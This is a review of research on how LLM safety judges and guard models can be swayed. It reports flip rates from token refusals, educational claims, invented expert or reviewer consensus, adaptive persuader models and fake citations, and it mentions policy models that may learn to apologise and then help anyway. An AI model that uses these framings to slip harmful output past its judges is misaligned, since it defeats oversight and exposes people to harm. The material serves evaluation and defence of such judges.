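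Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same response. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the judges score the original responses three times, and defined each judge's noise floor as the share of responses on which its three verdicts differed. They counted a flip rate as a real effect only if its whole margin of error lay above that floor. This test is slightly strict because three scorings leave more chances for a judge's verdict to change than the two that a flip compares. The service that ran Llama Guard 4 didn't permit the repeats, so its floor comes from repeated scoring of altered responses.

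The table gives flip rates in percent for harmful answers.

| Added text | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token refusal | 19.9 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Educational claim | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Reflection on ethics | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
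| Mock reasoning | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Moralising ending | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Noise floor* | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

### Different judges, different weak spots

The token refusal changed 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts but hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. The educational claim changed 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct "unsafe" verdicts but had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-Chat contradicted itself so often that its changed verdicts aren't evidence for or against an effect. Two evaluations that use different judges can therefore be wrong about different responses, so comparing their percentages won't cancel out the errors.

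Asking the judge several times doesn't help much. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, the token refusal still flipped 18.2 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. With the educational claim added, Llama Guard 4 accepted 11.9 percent of the harmful answers all three times.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard model that reasons before it labels, stayed within its noise floor for every text. Its reasoning may be the cause, but Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly as well when its output was limited to about a dozen words, so a judge can evidently resist these texts without writing any reasoning. None of the general-purpose judges was a frontier model, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

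Any extra text might confuse a judge, even if it offers no excuse. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025), putting harmless answers before and after harmful ones raised the share of harmful answers that WildGuard, an open guard, missed from 2 percent to 100 percent. Length alone can't explain the results in the table, though, because the disclaimer is longer than either the educational claim or the token refusal, yet it flipped far fewer verdicts on the vulnerable judges.

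The token refusal probably works because judges learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), an earlier test of safety judges, points out that models usually apologise when they refuse, which makes an apology strong evidence of a safe response. A judge that relies on this will be right about nearly every response that opens with an apology, but it can be fooled by one that apologises and then helps anyway. Training can also lead models to respond this way.

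It is less clear why the educational claim works on Llama Guard 4. The disclaimer also describes the material as educational, yet it flipped only 2.2 percent of that guard's verdicts. Unlike the educational claim, the disclaimer names no institution or authorised exercise, and it states that acting on the material would be illegal. Either difference could matter. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their two most effective texts each combine several elements, and they didn't test the elements separately.

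### Tone without a claim

The token refusal and the educational claim each assert something new, so they arguably change more than style. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported the tone-only texts separately, including the one they added to refusals. These flipped 2.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7 percent of Llama Guard 4's, while texts that added a claim flipped 6.2 and 5.3 percent. For every other language-model judge, tone-only texts flipped at most 0.6 percent.

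The tone-only effects are several times the two judges' noise floors, but they are less certain than the main results. The reflection on ethics moved 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts towards "safe" and 5 towards "unsafe", a difference that could be due to chance. An effect of this size hardly matters for a benchmark score, but it could matter in training.

Some texts backfired and led the judge to flag harmful answers it had previously missed. The disclaimer and the mock reasoning each led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch 10 such answers, and the moralising ending led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16. The moralising ending calls the information dangerous, which may have helped the model recognise the harm. The table shows zeros for these cases because a flip rate leaves out verdicts that were wrong to begin with.

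The texts added to refusals had little effect on the language model judges, none of which flipped more than 2.3 percent of its correct verdicts. The keyword matcher did far worse. When a sentence promising the requested information was added before each refusal, it flagged all 287 refusals that it had previously passed.

### Which answers flipped, and whether people agreed

The token refusal flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdicts most often on disinformation (13 of 28 answers), sexual content (15 of 34) and physical harm (10 of 34). The educational claim flipped Llama Guard 4's verdicts most often on privacy (14 of 40) and disinformation (6 of 18). Neither judge flipped on any answer about malware or hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence stands out more against code than it does in prose.

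That explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o-mini also flipped on only 2 of 33 answers about economic harm and 2 of 40 about government decisions, and answers on those topics aren't usually written in code. The malware result is also uncertain because it rests on only 17 answers. Even if GPT-4o-mini's true flip rate on malware were 10 percent, 17 answers would show no flips about one time in six.

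The effect also depended on which model wrote the answer. The token refusal flipped 39 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on answers from Vicuna-13B and 26 percent on those from Llama-2-7B, but only 8 percent on those from either GPT model. Weaker models' harmful answers may be more borderline and so easier to excuse, though nobody tested this.

One author and a student from the same laboratory checked a sample of 100 flips and 45 other cases. The student labelled 40 of the cases without knowing the hypothesis. They found the original content intact in all 145 cases and confirmed 90 of the flips as errors by the judge, including all 44 that went from "unsafe" to "safe". The other 10 were supposed refusals that contained usable harmful content, so the benchmark's labels were wrong. About half of the sampled flips came from the keyword matcher, however, so the check is weaker evidence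 about language-model judges than its size suggests.

### Grading only the content

A different grading prompt almost removed GPT-4o-mini's weakness to the token refusal. It told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the response contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. The token refusal then flipped 1.7 percent of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 19.9 percent.

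The original prompt already included an instruction to grade content rather than tone, and a warning that a response that starts by refusing but then supplies the details is unsafe. Zhou and colleagues attribute the new prompt's better results to its narrow focus on content. The original prompt also mentions refusals several times, mostly as a sign that a response is safe, so an opening apology matches several phrases associated with the wrong verdict. If that is the reason, the warning failed partly because of the text around it, much as single rules had less effect in the list of 57.

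The new prompt had a small drawback. Adding a stern lecture to refusals flipped 2.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, up from 0.4 percent under the old prompt. Zhou and colleagues compared the two prompts on only one model.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, also instructed their judge that disclaimers do not make actionable help safe, and that partial help is harmful if someone could use it. Under their rule for role-play, a character who only passes the harmful question on to another character has given no help, so the response is safe unless someone in the story answers usefully.

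One of the three researchers labelled 624 responses by hand to test this prompt. The judge missed 3 of the 366 harmful responses and raised false alarms on 6 of the 258 safe ones. An older prompt from StrongREJECT, the benchmark whose style the content-only prompt follows, produced 30 misses and 29 false alarms. An intermediate draft missed one harmful response but raised 24 false alarms. A judge therefore has to recognise harmless role-play as well as distrust disclaimers, and the distrust is easier to get from a prompt.

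In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) had their judge grade from 1 to 5 how far a response fulfils the harmful request. A cheerful refusal gets 1, and real instructions given reluctantly get 4 or 5. In the trained model's prompt, they warned about hypothetical, fictional, educational and role-play framings, but they didn't repeat the warning to the judge.

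Some safety rules now allow discussion of harmful topics but not instructions for causing harm. The rules in *PL-Guard* allow fictional, hypothetical, historical and journalistic discussion as long as the response gives no actionable guidance for wrongdoing. Those in *CourtGuard* (2026) allow educational discussion without instruction. Under either set, a judge can accept that a response is a story or a lesson and still find it unsafe.

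Better wording may not be enough when the safety rules are unusual. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges unusual definitions of safety, and the judges mostly kept applying their default standards. A content-only prompt may work well because it matches the standard the judge already applies. A newspaper could have more trouble getting its judge to accept graphic detail in war reporting.

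Alloula and colleagues also gave judges irrelevant background information, such as explanations of slang that a request didn't contain, and their accuracy hardly changed. Judges can evidently ignore text that has nothing to do with the case, but an educational claim is harder to ignore because it looks relevant.

### When a framing should count

A framing should affect the judge's verdict when it changes how much harm the response would do. That depends on whether the judge can check the claim and whether the content would be just as harmful if the claim were true.

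A judge can usually check a claim of fiction by reading the response. Often the fictional framing makes no difference to the harm, as with Mia's four settings, but some harms depend on how readers take the words. A threat between characters threatens no real person, and a false news report in a novel deceives nobody until someone copies it out. This may partly explain why the judges' flips included so much disinformation and no malware, because context sometimes changes the effect of a false report but doesn't stop code from running. It doesn't explain Llama Guard 4's flips on privacy, because saying that personal data is for a university course doesn't make it less private.

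Judges can also give a fictional framing too much weight as evidence of guilt. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) describes a group of judging models that assessed an answer about hiding a body in a film. They correctly reasoned that specific methods remain usable outside the film, but they also treated the film framing as a likely attempt to get around safety measures. A judge that reasons this way about every crime scene will wrongly flag many screenwriters.

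An educational claim is harder to check, but whether it is true rarely matters, because a poisoner can follow the same recipe as a chemistry lecturer. Teaching people to recognise a fraud seldom requires a script for committing one, so a judge can check whether the response gives more detail than the lesson needs. In the JailbreakBench test, the claim was also weak evidence because it appeared in the response, and a model answering a stranger cannot verify that the stranger is enrolled on a course. A developer's statement that the product serves a university's security laboratory would be better evidence.

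Claims of authorisation are different because their truth can decide the case, as it did for the school's network administrator. To check such a claim, the judge needs evidence from outside the request and the response.

### How judges handle permissions and stories

Some judges handle authorisation well when they have evidence. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on operations that AI agents carry out for people, such as paying a refund. For each operation they wrote four sets of evidence, two that permitted it and two that didn't, so a guard that always allowed or always blocked the operation would be wrong half the time.

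Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard were right in all 160 test cases. Qwen3Guard, which applies a fixed list of harmful content types, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because a refund doesn't look harmful. GPT-OSS Safeguard resisted unsupported claims in those cases, but it did worse on 1,215 requests from access-control software. It was right 84.2 percent of the time and wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests, including one from a woman seeking access to an expense claim she had submitted herself.

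Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that an unsupported claim of authorisation raised approval of harmful requests from 15.6 to 29.8 percent, averaged over nine open models. Approval rose to 22.5 percent even when the claim was labelled unverified. In a related test, telling models to reject unverified claims made some more careful, led others to refuse legitimate requests and did not protect the rest. Hu recommends that software record whether anyone has verified a claim and keep that record attached to the claim so that a later summary can't omit it.

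Fewer measurements exist for fictional framings. Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as stories, and checked with a human annotator that the safety labels still held. The judge from HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses before the rewrite and 18 after. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 2 to 1. The three judges that missed more also raised fewer false alarms, so the stories seem to have made them more lenient in general.

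These are older guards, and the test changed the style of the whole response instead of adding a claim to it. Judges also disagree with one another about fiction. *Voices Across Registers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had four judges score responses written as fan fiction, and the share that each called harmful ranged from about 53 to 69 percent. Eiras and colleagues had also tested three of the four, so the result is weak evidence about newer judges. A cleaner test would leave a harmful answer unchanged and put a plain statement that it is fiction in front of it. None of the nine texts from Zhou and colleagues does this.

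## Judges that change their verdict when someone argues with them

Zhou and colleagues wrote their added sentences in advance, so they couldn't respond to the judge's reasons. Someone who can reply to a judge can address those reasons directly. In *Jagged Judges*, published in August 2026, researchers at Meta let judges reach a verdict and then argued for the opposite one.

Nine frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI served as judges on six datasets, three of them about safety. WildGuard and AEGIS contain requests and responses, which the judges checked against a list of harms. HH-RLHF contains conversations in which people tried to provoke an assistant into harmful answers. The other datasets cover toxic text, AI-written text and answers to political questions. For each set of criteria, the judges gave a two-way verdict, such as safe or unsafe, in one task and a score from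 1 to 5 in another. The political answers had two sets of criteria and the other datasets had one each, which made 14 tasks in all.

### Fixing the first verdict and challenging it

The Meta researchers first asked each judge for a verdict without any pressure, using the least random setting where the model offered one. They took the first valid verdict as the baseline. On the two-way scale, any change from the baseline counts as a flip. On the five-point scale, a score has to move at least two places, so 4 to 2 counts but 4 to 3 doesn't. Taken literally, this rule also counts a fall from 5 to 3, although 3 still means "moderately unsafe" on the WildGuard scale. Some five-point flips towards "safe" may therefore not mean that the judge accepted the response.

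The mildest challenge is only a question about whether the judge is sure. The second is an argument for the opposite verdict, and the third presents such an argument as coming from an expert with 15 years in content moderation. The strongest scripted challenge presents three arguments, each supposedly from an independent reviewer who disagreed with the judge. Models wrote all the arguments beforehand, and the expert and reviewers are fictional. Each challenge ran for ten turns, and a further test shuffled all four.

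In the last test, a second model wrote a new challenge every turn. Its instructions were to find the weakest point in the judge's reasoning, drop arguments that had failed and sound like a real person. They did not require it to be truthful. GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Grok-4.1 Reasoning each served as the persuader. After each turn, GPT-5 read the judge's reply and recorded the judge's current verdict.

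### How often the verdicts changed

The judges rarely changed their verdicts when nobody challenged them. The researchers repeated the same question ten times, inserted random strings of characters into the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these checks, each judge changed between 2 and 9 percent of its verdicts.

The reported flip rates range from 25 to 71 percent under scripted pushback and from 62 to 91 percent under the adaptive persuader. These ranges are across tasks, with each rate averaged over the nine judges, so they don't describe the firmest and weakest judge. The first range matches the results for invented consensus on two-way verdicts, and most other scripted challenges flipped fewer verdicts. The second counts a verdict as flipped if any of the three persuaders changed it. The average flip rates under the persuader by the tenth turn,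 54.5 percent for two-way verdicts and 44.5 percent for scores, are probably a better guide to what one persuader can do.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped on the safety datasets.

| Dataset and scale | Mild doubt | Counter-argument | Claimed expert | Invented consensus | All four shuffled | Adaptive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, two-way | 28.0 | 17.9 | 20.3 | 29.0 | 28.2 | 69.7 |
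| WildGuard, 1–5 | 11.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 39.5 | 21.1 | 76.4 |
| AEGIS, two-way | 33.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 78.6 |
| AEGIS, 1–5 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 25.3 | 72.3 |
| HH-RLHF, two-way | 19.4 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 44.0 | 24.6 | 73.8 |
| HH-RLHF, 1–5 | 11.6 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 81.8 |

In every row, asking "are you sure?" flipped more safety verdicts than giving an argument. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), which reuses these challenges on medical models that read images, notes that this kind of mild doubt supplies no argument, evidence or authority. A judge that changes its verdict in response is reacting only to being questioned. Repetition seems to matter. Across all six datasets, mild doubt flipped 14.0 percent of two-way verdicts on the first turn, fewer than a counterargument did, but 26.7 percent by the tenth. Perhaps an argument gives the judge something to rebut, while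 a repeated question just suggests that the answer was wrong.

A judge that gives consistent verdicts when no one argues with it may still change them under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed only 2 percent of its verdicts in the checks without pressure, the lowest rate of the nine judges, but 44 percent under sustained pressure. A developer who tests a judge by asking the same question several times would learn little about how it handles an objection.

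### Towards "safe" or towards "unsafe"

Across all the datasets, flips on two-way verdicts leaned towards the stricter answer, and flips on the five-point scale leaned towards the more lenient one. The two-way safety results were closer to even, with 49 percent of flips going towards "unsafe" on WildGuard, 59 percent on AEGIS and 61 percent on HH-RLHF. On the five-point scale, those shares were 23, 37 and 22 percent. The Meta researchers suggest that a score can move towards leniency one point at a time, whereas a two-way verdict has to switch all at once. That may be right, but the shares also depend on how many responses the judges first called unsafe, since only those can become safe.

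Comparing two challenges on the same responses avoids that problem, because the first verdicts are the same. With two-way verdicts on WildGuard, 72.5 percent of the flips caused by the claimed expert went towards "unsafe", compared with 22.8 percent for invented consensus. Multiplying the remaining shares by the flip rates shows roughly how many verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe". For invented consensus it was 16 to 22 in every 100 judgements, depending on the safety dataset, and for the single expert it was 4 to 6. Inventing three reviewers who agreed was therefore about four times as effective as inventing one expert at getting a response accepted. Some of those changes would have corrected false alarms, but the rest were new misses.

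### Correct verdicts lost and wrong ones put right

Five of the six datasets have correct labels, so the researchers could classify a flip as corrupting if it moved away from the label and correcting if it moved towards it. Under the scripted challenges, 56 to 63 percent of flips were corrupting, compared with 70 percent under the adaptive persuader. Correcting flips significantly outnumbered corrupting ones in only 3 of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge. Two of those 3 used the five-point scale on WildGuard, one with a counterargument and the other with a claimed expert, and few scores flipped in either.

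A judge that is usually right has more right verdicts than wrong ones, so even random flips would mostly turn right verdicts into wrong ones. A high share of such flips therefore doesn't mean that judges prefer bad arguments. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two general-purpose answers and then challenged the choice. The models flipped 54 percent of their wrong choices and 45 percent of their right ones. But 68 percent of the first choices were right, so 64 percent of the flips made the result worse.

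The judges thus had some ability to tell when they were wrong, though not enough to make challenging them worthwhile. If there are only two possible verdicts, 30 percent of verdicts flip, and 60 percent of those flips go from right to wrong while the rest go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by six percentage points.

When the judges in that experiment changed their choice, they usually gave new reasons that had little in common with the old ones. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the judges were rationalising after the fact. This is weak evidence on its own, since a judge that had really changed its mind would also need new reasons. But such a judge would probably also identify the mistake in its first answer, and Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring this before a judge may change its verdict.

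### Disagreement among judges as a warning

In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor of which verdicts would flip was the size of the majority among the nine judges' first verdicts. Larger majorities went with fewer flips in all 84 combinations of task and challenge. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was negative in every case, with an average strength of 0.59, and ranged from −0.34 to −0.77 on the safety tasks. Asking one judge the same question repeatedly was a weaker predictor, with a strength of 0.42, but it needs only one model.

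Judges probably change their verdicts partly because some responses are hard to classify. On the WildGuard responses, invented consensus flipped 37.0 percent of two-way verdicts where human labellers had split, compared with 26.6 percent where they had all agreed. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the judges often changed their verdicts even on cases that people found clear. Dutta and Moharir saw a similar pattern with only two judges. The flip rate was 43 percent where the judges had first agreed and 75 percent where they had disagreed, though they had disagreed on only 17 of the 100 pairs.

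Agreement among judges is less informative than disagreement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate frontier models. Judges can also be persuaded on the same prompts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports a test of appeals to authority on pairs of recent language-model judges. When the first judge changed its verdict on a prompt, the second did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when the first kept its verdict. A developer could reasonably send split verdicts to a person, but shouldn't assume that a unanimous panel would resist the same argument.

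### Hard cases, constant opposition and missing reasoning

The Meta researchers mostly picked borderline cases, because clear ones would rarely flip. They also reran the two-way WildGuard test on 100 responses drawn at random. Invented consensus flipped 16.3 percent of verdicts instead of 29.0 percent, and the other scripted challenges also flipped fewer. The adaptive persuader was as effective as before, flipping 70.3 percent. The table's figures for scripted challenges are therefore probably too high for ordinary traffic, though the rerun covered only one dataset and one scale.

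The challenges also argued against the judge's first verdict, whichever it was. An attacker who wants a harmful response accepted would argue only for "safe", so many of the flips in the table would not help them. Because every challenge contradicted the judge, it is also hard to tell whether the arguments convinced the judges or the judges just gave way to disagreement.

Dutta and Moharir tried to separate persuasion from a reaction to being challenged. When their challenges always opposed the judge's choice, 49 percent of choices flipped. When the challenges argued for an answer picked without regard to the judge's choice, 19.4 percent flipped. Some drop was inevitable, since about half of the second set would have supported the judge. But the judges abandoned an answer the challenge supported about as often as they switched to one, which looks more like a reaction to being challenged than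 persuasion. A neutral request to reconsider flipped no choices, so the wording of the challenge must have mattered somehow.

Another limit is that the Meta researchers switched reasoning off for the OpenAI and Claude models but left it on for both Gemini models and one of the two versions of Grok-4.1. Those three judges kept their verdicts most often, but apart from the other Grok, the judges without reasoning came from different companies, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The two Groks offer the closest comparison. Averaged over all the challenges, the version with reasoning changed 17 percent of its two-way verdicts on WildGuard, 11 percent on AEGIS and 19 percent on HH-RLHF, compared with 42, 43 and 47 percent for the version without it.

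Those are large gaps, but they come from one pair of models that may differ in more than reasoning. The reasoning version also did worse on some measures. It changed more of its verdicts on whether a text was AI-written and contradicted itself in 12 percent of plain repetitions, compared with 3 percent for the other version. Establishing whether reasoning caused the gaps would take a controlled test of the same judge with and without written reasoning.

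### Why most judges never face a reply

Filters, and judges that score benchmarks or give rewards, usually read each response once, so nobody argues with them. The Meta researchers acknowledge this and consider their checks without pressure the most relevant to such judges. They have in mind future systems where, for example, a user appeals a moderation decision and the same judge reconsiders it.

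Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared how often models accept a counterargument when it comes as a user's reply and when it appears in a single prompt alongside their own first answer. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected counterarguments from other models that had chosen a different answer. On average, the models adopted the other answer 56.1 percent of the time when the counterargument came as a user's reply and 43.6 percent when it was in a single prompt. They gave up a correct answer about 45 percent of the time after a user's reply and 31 percent with a single prompt. Only GPT-4o mini was easier to sway with a single prompt.

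A single pass therefore makes persuasion less effective but doesn't prevent it. It also protects a judge from insistence without reasons, which worked better than reasoning in Kim and Khashabi's conversations. A user who wrote only that the answer should be, for example, C won 84.5 percent of the time.

The writer of a response can still include an appeal to a one-pass judge, as with the educational claims and token refusals, but has to guess what the judge will object to and can't retry the same judgement. The adaptive persuader's figures of 62 to 91 percent therefore don't apply to this kind of judge. A model trained on the judge's scores is a partial exception, because it can try many responses in separate judgements and learn from the results.

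### Seven appeals inside a wrong answer

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested appeals of this kind on mathematics, where a solution's correctness doesn't depend on who praises it. The researchers took up to 100 problems from each of six collections and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judges, ranging from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o, scored each solution from 0 to 5 without giving reasons, then scored the same solutions with an appeal added.

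The table covers the four judges that Hwang and colleagues analysed most closely, which makes 24 combinations of judge and collection for each appeal.

| Appeal | What the added sentence claims | Combinations in which the score rose | Average rise in those combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and deserves fair treatment in return | 23 | 2.3% |
| Consistency | The judge has given similar solutions high marks | 22 | 3.6% |
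| Identity | A model built for logic would naturally agree | 20 | 2.3% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is expert enough to see its merits | 16 | 1.2% |
| Majority | About 93 percent of people agree with it | 11 | 1.4% |
| Pity | The writer did their best in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% |

The averages leave out every combination in which the score stayed level or fell, so they overstate the overall effect. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four judges, lowered its scores by 2.6 to 6.5 percent on all six collections when a solution claimed majority support. It also lowered them on five of the six when a solution claimed an expert's approval. Appeals to pity may have done badly because most of them admit that the solution may have flaws, which is a fair reason to mark it down.

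Even the successful appeals had small effects. A 3.6 percent rise on a score of 3.5 is about an eighth of a point. The four judges had already given these wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5, so their failure to penalise the errors mattered more than the appeals. Pairs of appeals worked better. Combining appeals to consistency and identity raised the scores given by one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, by 5.8 to 10.6 percent. When that judge compared two wrong solutions, an appeal to consistency raised the first one's share of wins from 36 to 42 percent.

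Larger models weren't reliably safer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 raised its scores in response to more of the appeals than the 8-billion version did, and GPT-4o did so more often than GPT-4o mini. Hwang and colleagues also tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-14B. An instruction to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened some appeals, including consistency, but not reciprocity or identity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because the appeal often appeared in the judge's justification.

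### From mathematics to safety

The maths experiment shows that a judge can give credit for a sentence that contains no evidence, even when it reads the answer only once. Its percentages don't apply to safety judging. A small rise in a score may never change a safe-or-unsafe verdict, though it could matter in GRPO training, where scores are relative.

The instruction to ignore persuasion also suits mathematics better than safety, where a genuine authorisation can change the correct verdict. A safety judge can still disregard an appeal to consistency, such as a claim in the response that the judge has passed many like it. A one-pass judge has no record to check, and the content would be just as harmful if the claim were true.

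Appeals to authority still work on newer judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that fake citations changed about 30 percent of verdicts for every text-generating judge tested, including Claude Opus with reasoning turned on. These tests used general benchmarks. On safety tasks, citations may also sway judges because safe responses about misinformation often cite sources. *Safer or Luckier?* tested added citations on safety judges for that reason. It also tested added offers to help with something else, which often follow a refusal.

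Emotional appeals look less dangerous, since they were the least effective of the seven persuasion methods that *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) compared in conversations about factual and safety questions. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, repeating a misleading claim alone flipped 32 percent of answers within three turns, and adding a claimed authority raised that to 40 percent.

The evidence on majority claims is mixed. Invented consensus was the strongest scripted challenge in *Jagged Judges*, but the claim that 93 percent of people agreed was one of the weakest appeals in the maths experiment. Much of the difference may be because the three invented reviewers each gave an argument, while the 93 percent claim came with none. Still, a majority claim without arguments can also sway reasoning judges. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers inserted false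 statements that most people preferred the wrong answer, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped sharply on questions of human preference. The model typically began its written reasoning with an independent assessment, then noted the majority's view and gradually revised the assessment to fit it. Reasoning models resisted better on factual questions, where they could check the answer. A safety judge that reads "three reviewers approved this response" can still check the response itself, even though it cannot check the reviewers.

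## The same safety judge with and without written reasoning

A judge that writes out its reasoning can check a claim such as "three reviewers approved this response", but it may also just repeat the claim. Both gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and the reasoning version of Grok did well compared with the judges they were tested against, but it would be fairer to train one model with and without written reasoning, or to switch a single judge's reasoning on and off.

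### Training a guard to look behind a disguise

Reasoning should help a safety judge detect harmful requests that have been disguised. If someone hides a request for a person's private records in a detective story, a judge that considers the story's purpose may detect the request, which a judge relying on surface patterns may miss.

Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, trained a guard to look for the intent behind fictional, role-play and educational disguises. They started with Llama-Guard-3-8B, which caught 51.3 percent of the disguised harmful prompts in a public test set. They gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 training prompts with the correct labels. For each prompt, it wrote a reflection of two to four sentences that named any disguise, stated whether the underlying intent was harmful, and listed the signs. They then trained the guard to write a similar reflection before its verdict.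 The trained guard caught 92.1 percent of the disguised prompts, and the share of JailbreakBench attacks that got past it fell from 10.3 to 1.8 percent.

One prompt asked a "noir detective" for a background check using "every trick in the book", and dismissed privacy as irrelevant to the story. The original guard passed the prompt, but the trained guard flagged it, writing that the role-play obscured an interest in harmful investigative methods.

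Training can change a guard's verdicts whether or not the guard learns to reason, so Lin and colleagues also tested versions that left out part of the method. The table gives percentages, with false alarm rates calculated from other figures they report.

| Version of the guard | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 | 5 |
| Told to reflect, no training | 48.7 | 5 |
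| Trained on labels only | 84.5 | 10 |
| Trained on reflections written without seeing the label | 84.8 | 12 |
| Trained on reflections written to fit the label | 92.1 | 15 |

Most of the improvement came from the labels. Reflections added 7.6 percentage points, but only when GPT-4o-mini was given the answer before writing them. Without it, GPT-4o-mini may have written reflections that excused some harmful prompts, which would have trained the guard to do the same.

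The guard trained on reflections caught more harmful disguised prompts, but it also raised more false alarms. Of the disguised prompts that the guard flagged, 78.9 percent were really harmful after training on labels and 71.0 percent after training on reflections. Training on reflections led the guard to flag fewer undisguised prompts, so it had become stricter only about disguised ones, including harmless ones such as a request to play an editor reviewing a controversial academic article.

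The trained guard still missed some harmful prompts, typically after concluding in its reflection that the intent was "educational" or "benign". Four of the five JailbreakBench attacks that it missed used elaborate framings to disguise the request, such as a novelist researching a thriller about money laundering. These results come from a single training run, and the guard judged prompts, not responses. A judge that reads the response needs to guess less about intent, because it can check whether the novelist received usable instructions.

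### One base model, trained twice

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) made a more direct comparison by training two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same GuardReasoner training cases with the same schedule. One copy learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, while the other learned to give only the labels.

The model's average F1 score across harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. F1 combines the share of harmful items a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. Na trained each version three times, and the difference is well within the variation between runs.

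On T5-base, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97. Na treats this only as supporting evidence, since models of that type can have trouble with long outputs for other reasons. The published GuardReasoner-1B, trained with the full reasoning method and its additional training stage, scored 82.05, only 0.63 points higher than a single round of training on labels.

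Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier about a third the size of the Llama model. It scored 82.90 without writing anything, using roughly a hundredth of the compute. LeanGuard has a different architecture, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that a guard can do well on these benchmarks without it. The benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, since most of their cases require a single decision about a familiar kind of harm.

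*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guards that also read images. For judging responses, it suggests a label with a well-calibrated probability may be at least as accurate as a verdict with reasoning. A guard that gives only a label can also check an answer while the model is still writing it, and stop most harmful answers before they are finished.

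### Whether the verdict comes first

Why would reasoning make so little difference? Na proposes that the guard has effectively reached its verdict by the time it has read the input, and then writes reasoning to support it. Let $\hat{y}_0$ be the verdict that the guard would give from the input alone and $\hat{y}$ the verdict it gives after reasoning. If

$$\Pr[\hat{y} = \hat{y}_0] \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

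then reasoning can change a mistaken first verdict on at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs.

Two tests seem to support a small $\epsilon$. In the first, Na had the guard redo its reasoning several times for each input and took the majority verdict. This changed the verdict on 5.08 percent of inputs. In the second, Na fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to the guard's state at the verdict and applied it to earlier states. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

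If the judge reaches its verdict before it writes its reasoning, the excuse in that reasoning may not cause the miss. In that case, a judge that wrote "this is a drama exercise" and passed Mia's four laptop settings would have passed them anyway, and training it not to write that sentence would only hide the problem.

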